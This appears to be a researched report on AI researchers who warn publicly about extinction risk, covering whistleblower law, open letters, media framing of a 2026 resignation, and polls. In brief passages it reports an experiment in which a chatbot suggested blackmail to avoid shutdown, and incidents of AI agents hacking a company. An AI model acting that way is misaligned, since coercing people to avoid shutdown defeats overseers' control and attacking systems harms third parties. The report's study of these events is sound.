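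Google and Gebru agree that Google tried to keep its name off the paper and that she was out of the company within days of objecting. They disagree about whether she resigned and whether her warning was the reason for her departure. Her case also shows that a researcher can run into trouble without predicting extinction. Gebru has become a prominent critic of such predictions. The dispute made the paper famous, so it probably reached far more people than it would have if Google had not objected to it.

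In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or disclosing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares he stood to lose at nearly $2 million. The company backed down after the press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause.

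If Altman is right, nobody lost any shares for speaking, but the threat of losing them could still have kept people quiet. Nobody outside the company can say how many people signed the agreement and then kept a criticism to themselves, because its terms forbade them to say so.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, while a current Google DeepMind employee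 signed under his own name. The anonymous signatures are direct evidence of fear, but they don't show how likely OpenAI was to punish its employees.

Some later cases are harder to judge. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that coworkers who see it may draw their own conclusions. Coworkers may do so even if the company is telling the truth.

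Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 without any known retaliation. When a newspaper implied that he had left to criticise Google, he replied that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and had also said that he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

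Hinton's explanation shows why a researcher might stay quiet even if the employer does nothing to discourage speaking out. A senior employee who says that AI may be disastrous creates a problem for colleagues he may like and respect, and reporters will treat his remark as news about the company. Hinton could afford to retire, which removed the conflict. Jacob Coxon gave up much more for the same freedom by leaving Anthropic before his equity vested.

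### What whistleblower law covers

Gee distinguishes early warners from whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing. Most whistleblower laws are designed for the latter. Sayidali and colleagues explain that these laws did little for the people who wrote the 2024 letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) | Most federal civil servants | Lawbreaking, waste, abuse of authority, or a specific danger to public health or safety |
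| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act (1998) | Workers in public and private jobs | Crimes, miscarriages of justice, or danger to someone's health or safety |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of leading AI developers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | Violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger |

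The British law covers some dangers that involve no rule-breaking, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Cranor warns that British workers take a risk if they go outside the recognised channels, and that no independent state agency investigates their complaints. The American law for civil servants provides for such an agency, and it protects employees whose reports turn out to be wrong, so long as they reasonably believed them.

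SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI systems, forbids developers from punishing protected employees or using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a dangerous result may not qualify, although California's general law still protects her if she reports a crime or a breach of regulations.

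The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in Congress on 15 May 2025, would protect many more people. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from going to the government, and reports that 22 groups had written in support of the bill. Employees who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

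The bill had not passed by early November 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

California's rules may also change. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, a separate federal bill on AI safety, was part of a package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a revised version that would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

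Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would do much for a researcher whose concern is general. Both are designed for reports to the authorities or within the company, such as a report that the company concealed a failed safety test. A researcher who thinks that nobody will be able to control superhuman machines has an argument she could have formed by reading published papers, and officials can't investigate it as misconduct. She would probably want to make that argument to the public, but neither measure is designed for interviews.

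Lawmakers could also pay people to come forward. Under US financial law, people whose information helps regulators penalise a company can receive 10 to 30 per cent of any sanctions above $1 million. A $50 million penalty would bring them $5 million to $15 million, more than Kokotajlo risked. Legal 500 notes that the AI bill offers no such rewards. Rewards drawn from penalties also would not help people who warn about dangers that are still legal, because a company is penalised only if it breaks the law.

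### Mistaking silence for disagreement

Even a researcher with nothing to lose may stay silent if she thinks hardly anyone agrees with her. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for when many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that few others do. Each person takes the others' silence as a sign that they are unconcerned, and her own silence gives them the same impression.

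The clearest measurements concern climate policy. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed more than 6,000 Americans about measures such as a carbon tax and a switch to renewable electricity. Between 66 and 80 per cent supported the policies, but people guessed that only 37 to 43 per cent did. Supporters therefore thought they were in the minority. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap across 125 countries in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. In their survey, 69 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, but people estimated that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would.

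AI researchers can badly misjudge what their colleagues think, at least about technical matters. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 480 researchers who work on language and computers for their own views and for their guesses about their colleagues' views. Only 17 per cent agreed that existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in their field, but respondents had expected 47 per cent of their colleagues to agree.

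In the same survey, 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A researcher who thought she was the only worried person in her department would probably have been wrong. But the survey was done before ChatGPT, and years of publicity since then may have corrected that impression. Researchers who read about AI and extinction every week might now even overestimate how many of their colleagues are worried, which would leave the sceptics feeling alone.

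### How one person can decide whether a hundred speak

People who know that others agree with them may still wait for someone else to go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this waiting in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, while someone with a threshold of 20 waits until 20 others have acted.

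His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That one rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the riot ends with one person. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining. This change raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

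If *N* people have joined so far, the total at the next step is the number of people whose threshold is *N* or less. The process ends when the total stops changing, which happens at 100 in the first crowd and at 1 in the second.

Granovetter concluded that observers can't infer a crowd's feelings from its behaviour. A reporter would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens who watched one troublemaker, although the crowds differ by only one person in 100. Similarly, one laboratory could produce a hundred public warnings and another a single resignation, even if their staff were almost equally worried.

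A few people can also have a large effect. If someone in the second crowd persuades one more person to join unconditionally, there are two participants, then four, and eventually all 100 join.

The model simplifies real workplaces, where people care more about what their friends do than about how many people have spoken out, and may not know that number. Thresholds also change. An employer can easily dismiss one critic but would struggle to dismiss a whole department, so the risk to each person falls as more speak. But seeing an early speaker suffer for it may raise everyone else's threshold. Researchers who watched Gebru leave Google could have drawn either lesson, since she lost her job but thousands of people signed a letter supporting her.

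### Open letters

An open letter can get past the first few thresholds because the organisers can collect names in private and publish them all at once, so nobody has to speak first. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its statement on the risk of extinction this way on 30 May 2023, with more than 350 names. On the accompanying web page, it explained that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too, which pluralistic ignorance prevents.

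The statement was also only 22 words long and asked for no particular policy, so people who disagreed about regulation or the likelihood of extinction could all sign it. Hinton signed it alongside the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so an employee of one of these companies who later raised the subject could say that their boss had already done so.

Letters that ask for more tend to expose their signatories to more criticism. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Over 30,000 people eventually signed. In October 2025 the institute demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026 with over 1,100 signatories at launch.

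The letter's 1,100 signatories were about three times as many as the 2023 statement had on its first day, but this does not show that three times as many experts were worried. The field had grown, and organisers differ in whom they invite and how long they collect names before publishing. They also rarely say how many people they asked or how many refused, so the share who signed is usually unknown. AI Impacts found about 20,000 researchers to invite to its 2023 survey. If all 1,100 signatories had come from a group of that size, they would have made up between 5 and 6 per cent of it, and nobody could say whether the others disagreed, felt afraid or never saw the letter.

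A signature on an open letter may not show what the person believes. Early versions of the 2023 pause letter carried forged signatures, including one for Yann LeCun, who opposed it. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked people who had signed the letter for their reasons. Many did not expect a pause or share the letter's most dramatic fears, but wanted to draw attention to how fast companies were competing.

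People may also sign because others have signed. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Many surely supported him, but the employees were also about to sell shares at a high price, and anyone who refused to sign would have stood out. If Granovetter is right, the last people to sign any successful letter would never have acted on their own. Seven hundred signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than 700 independent judgments.

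A letter signed by a few well-known experts can refute the claim that no serious expert holds a view. Privately surveying a random sample of researchers is a better way to learn how common the view is.

### Bluntness and discretion

People who are worried about AI disagree about how openly to say so. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has urged them to say plainly what they believe. He argues that listeners who sense a speaker's embarrassment will also treat the danger as a shameful thing to believe in, but are more likely to take it seriously if she treats it as obvious and serious. He wants people to name the problem that actually worries them, without feigning certainty.

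Soares describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might one day help Iran build nuclear weapons. The official replied that he had bigger worries, including that machines might improve themselves and wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years. Soares also asked seven national security professionals for comments on his book, which he describes as blunt. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time.

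The evidence is suggestive but thin. Soares concedes that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment on the book, and those who agree to praise a book are not a random sample of its readers. One critic replied that such stories show which beliefs officials are ready to hear, not which way of speaking persuades them. The critic thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI systems had improved. Another writer supported bluntness in 2025 but recalled fierce resistance to the word "extinction" in a report drafted mostly in 2023, when he thought pushing harder would have backfired.

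Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought it might have become law if it had been slightly milder. Soares thought a bill about annual safety reports had obscured the danger that motivated it, so politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a promising industry. He admits the veto fits both explanations.

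The strongest defenders of discretion work inside the companies. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind told Soares that large companies let only employees they trust to avoid damaging headlines talk to journalists, and that communications staff often insist on checking podcasts before release. He expected that an employee who broke these rules would lose permission to give interviews rather than be fired at once. He thought he could do more good by improving safety from within, and that a ban on superhuman AI had no realistic chance. He warned against assuming that quiet colleagues are corrupt, because he said many simply disagree with Soares.

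Soares answered that safety researchers who appear in public on these terms mislead their listeners. People who hear hours of cheerful technical discussion may conclude that the scientists have matters under control. He thought researchers should consider resigning, and saying why, if their company let them speak only on condition that they never said they wished the whole industry would stop. The DeepMind researcher accepted that people might draw wrong conclusions from his interviews, but thought the risk was worth taking.

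Some of their disagreement is about facts that neither can easily check, such as how much influence a safety researcher has at a large company. An employee with valuable shares also has a motive to believe he is most useful staying there. But an employee's discretion misleads listeners less if they know about it. Someone who knows that a company can withdraw permission to speak will not treat an employee's calm tone as evidence that the technology is safe.

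The pressure also varies by company. An Anthropic employee who called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" wrote that he regularly said such things at work and that doing so had not hurt him much, though he doubted this was true elsewhere. An OpenAI employee who opposed a ban on advanced AI publicly supported a colleague's freedom to argue for one.

### What people can gain from a warning

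Some researchers benefit from giving warnings. A year after she left Google, Gebru founded a research institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. Kokotajlo started a forecasting organisation, and the US vice-president said he had read its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Donors have given large sums to groups that work on AI risk. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received a gift of cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars. A young researcher who finds the warnings convincing can now build a career on them, but she may find it harder to get a job at such a group if she comes to think the warnings are exaggerated.

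When Soares called for courage, he was also asking readers to preorder his book. Company leaders who sign warnings can seem responsible, and they also suggest to investors that their products are extremely powerful. Regulation may help them too, if smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

These rewards don't cancel the losses, because they often go to different people. Someone who is already well known can expect invitations and donations after a dramatic resignation, while a junior engineer whose visa depends on her employer may get a day of attention and then have to look for work. Assuming that everyone who warns about AI is after money, or that they are all making a sacrifice, will misjudge some of them. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk nearly $2 million is good evidence that he believed what he said, but weak evidence that he was right.

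## How news media select and frame AI warnings

For most of AI's history, researchers who decided to speak out needed a journalist to pass on their warning. Journalists reject far more stories than they publish. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge tried to explain which events become news, using Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed that an event is more likely to be reported if it is sudden, unexpected, negative and easy to understand, and if it involves powerful people. A warning about AI is negative, but it often lacks the other qualities.

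### From a worry to a story

A reporter first needs a recent event to write about. A researcher who has believed for ten years that AI may cause a catastrophe becomes news only when she does something new, such as resigning, publishing a book or signing an open letter.

The reporter also needs a source whose opinion editors will accept. Few journalists can check a claim about how future machines will behave, so they rely on job titles and prizes. In 2018 this favoured the industry. For *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford studied 760 articles about AI that six British outlets published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or projects. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities. These figures cover one country before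 ChatGPT, so they can't show who dominates coverage now.

Conflict makes a warning easier to write about, because the reporter can ask the other side to respond. Novelty is harder to provide, because the claim that AI might kill everyone already made headlines in 2014 and 2023. Anyone who repeats it needs new evidence or has to be someone reporters wouldn't expect to say it.

Finally, the story has to compete with the day's other news. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that newspapers, parliaments and other public arenas can each deal with only a limited number of problems at once. A warning can therefore fail to reach the public just because it comes out on the day of an election.

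News outlets may give more coverage to a famous person's vague remark in a dramatic week than to a careful technical report in a quiet one, because fame and timing can attract coverage whether or not a warning is true.

### Two sides and the experts in between

Journalists often protect themselves from charges of bias by quoting both sides. *Balance as bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, showed how this can mislead readers. It analysed a random sample of 636 articles about global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Another 35 per cent reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was much closer to what climate scientists thought. If 95 of 100 scientists agree and a reporter quotes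 one from each camp, readers may conclude that the field is evenly split.

Editors can't correct false balance in AI coverage by giving more space to the majority, because researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely. A television debate between someone sure that AI will kill everyone and someone who puts the chance at zero would leave out the views of most respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey.

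Reporters can also misstate expert opinion without staging a debate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* states, without citing a survey, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That may be true of *imminent* danger, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that most experts see no danger at all.

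### How much coverage is about extinction

The best available figure comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify negative effects of AI described in the 42,853 articles they could open, and to sort those effects into categories. It found at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles.

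Existential risks, including extinction, loss of control and misaligned AI, appeared in 7.2 per cent of the 16,312 articles. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6 per cent, and legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations in 32.9 per cent. Existential risks appeared in just under 3 per cent of all 42,853 articles.

Both percentages are rough. When Allaham and colleagues checked the model against 1,060 effects they had sorted by hand, it had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. They also lost about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, mostly to paywalls and dead links, so newspapers that charge readers may be underrepresented.

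Outlets on the right mentioned existential risk more often than outlets on the left (9.1 per cent versus 6.8 per cent). Among regions, European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned it most often, at 9 per cent, and African outlets least often.

Whether 7 per cent of critical articles is too little depends on the comparison. In the University College London survey, about the same share of AI researchers named existential risk or alignment and control as their greatest worry. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could argue that the danger deserves far more coverage.

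*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's other study, covers 12,385 articles from six countries. It has no separate category for existential risk, but it shows how much national priorities differ. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each type of harm.

| | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
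|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

In the United States, right-wing and left-wing outlets often raised different fears within the same category. Misuse appeared in 43.1 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2 per cent from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets worried that the government would "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. In articles about unsafe or faulty systems, left-wing outlets tended to describe chatbots with flimsy safeguards, and right-wing outlets described machines that might wipe out humanity. Only about 460 of the 7,893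 American articles came from outlets rated as right-wing, so the percentages for those outlets are less certain.

The two studies used the same news database and covered the same period, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both end almost two years before the largest burst of coverage.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Hardly anyone outside the industry knew of him. According to *Gândirea apocaliptică*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a *New York Times* essay, these were his first posts on X.

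Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his most famous claim, that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translates more of his thread into Croatian, including the reasoning around that claim. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but felt they needed to win the race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

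Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him as also admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Hubinger's estimate assumed no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, and that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave 70 per cent on the same assumption. If that report is accurate, journalists who quoted only "more than 10 per cent" presented a conditional forecast as an unconditional one.

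The audience was very large, but the published view counts are hard to reconcile. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), a hostile commentary, reported over 25 million views on 11 September. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported more than 115 million at about the same time, and the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported 169 million by 13 September. The lowest figure may count one of the later posts, and the higher ones the first post or the whole thread. X also counts repeat views, so 169 million views could have come from far fewer people.

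Reporters followed quickly, and Stanciuc's article appeared the next morning. That evening Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". According to the British magazine Prospect, the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." In an interview with CBS News (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough"*, 2026), Coxon compared the development of AI to *Terminator*, an image sceptics liked to mock. A week after the resignation, Brumfiel (2026) told American public radio listeners in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging.

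Much of the coverage simplified what Coxon had said. *Gizmodo* put the line about killing us all in its headline, but Stanciuc pointed out that Coxon's argument was more specific. Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals. The *Free Press Journal* reported this under a headline that called him a whistleblower, a word that usually suggests someone has exposed wrongdoing. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about it, but this is only partly fair, because the thread mentioned both a coordinated slowdown and a temporary ban.

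Other critics blamed the press for believing him. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused journalists of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Coxon did not mention awareness in the thread, so any journalists who reported that added it themselves. The AI commentator Gary Marcus rebuked CNN presenter Anderson Cooper and argued that the constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse.

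### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

People had been making the same claim for years, and some had more authority than Coxon. Two similar warnings came in 2024. Jan Leike publicly criticized OpenAI's priorities when he left in May, and Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 others published their "right to warn" letter in June. By paddo's figures, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's resignation post, which would put Leike's post at about 6 million.

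| | Leike, May 2024 | Letter, June 2024 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge | Co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI | 13 current and former staff of leading companies | Three years of training models |
| Money at risk | None widely reported | Nearly $2 million for Kokotajlo | Anthropic shares that had not vested |
| Wording | Safety had taken second place to products | Extinction, at the end of a list of risks | AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
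| Support | Sam Altman partly agreed | Hinton endorsed it | Hubinger and Anthropic's chief executive largely agreed |
| Recent incidents | None comparable | None comparable | Several attacks by AI agents |

Insider status can't explain the difference, since all of these people were insiders and Leike was more senior, but it probably helped reporters justify the story.

Coxon's financial sacrifice probably didn't start the surge either, because he told Axios about it only after the thread had gone viral. Anthropic employees have to stay six months before their shares vest, and he left after four. Learning this may have made later audiences trust him more.

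His wording shaped the coverage, because headline writers copied it. But plain language alone had not been enough, since Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had given their 2025 book an even blunter title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Support from colleagues may have mattered more. A company can often dismiss a former employee as disgruntled, but Hubinger still worked there and was responsible for the problem in question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". People with large followings also spread the thread. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) reports that investor Bill Ackman called it alarming and that former presidential candidate Andrew Yang joined in. Hour-by-hour figures could show whether the audience grew before or after these people responded,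 but nobody appears to have published any.

The clearest difference from 2024 is the run of incidents that AI companies had disclosed that summer. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* dates the first disclosure to July, when OpenAI reported that its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed its fourth such incident in the week Coxon resigned. His thread referred to the Hugging Face attack, so a reporter could connect his forecast to something that had already happened. Prospect suggests that the thread may have been a "final straw" for a public already uneasy about AI.

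That is plausible, but it is conjecture. Many other things changed between 2024 and 2026, including how powerful the systems were and how many people used them. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, wrote a warning that went viral before the summer's incidents, about six months before Coxon's. Some of Coxon's success may have been luck, which nobody can rule out with so few cases to compare.

### How long attention lasts

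In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists and may be serious, and specialists are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event makes people notice it, and they feel confident that society can solve it.
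3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would require a great deal of money or sacrifice, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored, while a newer problem enters its second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, although agencies and programmes created during the enthusiasm may continue to work on it.

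Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if it hurt only a minority, if its causes brought large benefits to a majority or a powerful few, and if it wasn't exciting enough to hold people's interest. Human extinction caused by AI fits this description poorly because it would hurt everyone, though it hasn't hurt anyone yet, and it is a popular plot in science fiction. But AI does bring large benefits to many users and investors, so Downs's third stage seems the easiest to imagine.

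The coverage after Coxon's resignation lasted for at least ten weeks. Over the first weekend, one researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind announced that they were leaving for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which gave reporters a new event. Two weeks after the resignation, journalists were also writing about the coverage itself. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in the *Irish Times*, Linehan (2026) complained that the coverage left readers short of answers. On 3 October, Newsroom America noted a *TIME* essay in which Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a 50 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

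In November some of the coverage turned to Coxon's character. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* describes an event at Stanford University where a professor asked him why he still owned OpenAI shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money", answered "I like money, bro", and admitted he wasn't sure he had been right to resign. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. On 19 November, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that he had joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters as the company's shares began trading, and had told AFP that only political action could slow AI companies down.

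Reporters were still covering other insiders. In mid-November, Business Today's *Anthropic researcher calls for AI slowdown* reported that an Anthropic employee named Lin saw a 20 per cent chance of AI removing "humanity from the equation" and wanted development to slow to a quarter of its current speed.

No published count shows how many articles appeared each week, so nobody can say how far attention had fallen by then. Downs also gave no fixed length for his stages, so November 2026 could fall in the second stage or the third, or the whole episode could be one of the occasional bursts that follow an earlier cycle in 2023. The model is therefore useful for describing what may come next, but not for predicting when it will happen.

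### Online creators

People who worry about AI can now warn the public without waiting for journalists to cover their concerns. For about a decade, wealthy technology donors mostly funded research and efforts to persuade elite institutions. Some AI safety groups now also pay people who make YouTube and TikTok videos.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. ControlAI, a British non-profit, sponsors videos on established channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen creators, some of whom had made videos about climate change or romance novels. Participants had to devote at least 60 per cent of what they published during the programme to AI's effects on society, including on jobs.

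This has greatly increased the groups' reach. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million. An episode of the popular science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. Creators can also reach different audiences. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, says about 70 per cent of her TikTok audience are women, many of them in East Africa and the African diaspora.

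Online creators also select and frame warnings. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then reached 10 million views. The new word referred to a detail in the research paper, but the title presented a minor part of an artificial test as the main story. This case fits the suspicion of Kasperson and colleagues that changing a message's symbols is the most powerful way to amplify a risk.

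The published figures measure how often people watched these videos, not whether the videos changed their minds. Even a creator who accepts the money may not be convinced. Hank Green, who made a paid video with ControlAI for his science channel, said he takes all viewpoints seriously but leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

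## Whether the public believes the warnings and ranks them as urgent

Polls are better than view counts for measuring whether people believe a warning. In repeated American polls in the autumn of 2026, most people said they were worried about AI and wanted the government to keep it under control, but very few named it as the country's biggest problem.

### How many people are worried

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Sixty-four per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

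That last figure may overstate support for the warnings, because agreeing requires no sacrifice and few people would say they want machines out of control. It is more informative when compared with the other answers. Respondents gave about the same importance to protecting workers, while only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China.

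Fewer people see a high risk of extinction from AI than of several other harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33 per cent saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, compared with 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent for eliminating many jobs, 62 per cent for leaving people unable to make their own decisions and 54 per cent for increasing inequality.

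A third of the population is a large share for a claim that many experts dismiss. But "high risk" has no fixed meaning. One person may call a 5 per cent chance of extinction high because so much is at stake, while another may use the word only for a chance above 50 per cent. The result therefore can't show whether the public is more worried than AI researchers, who gave probabilities.

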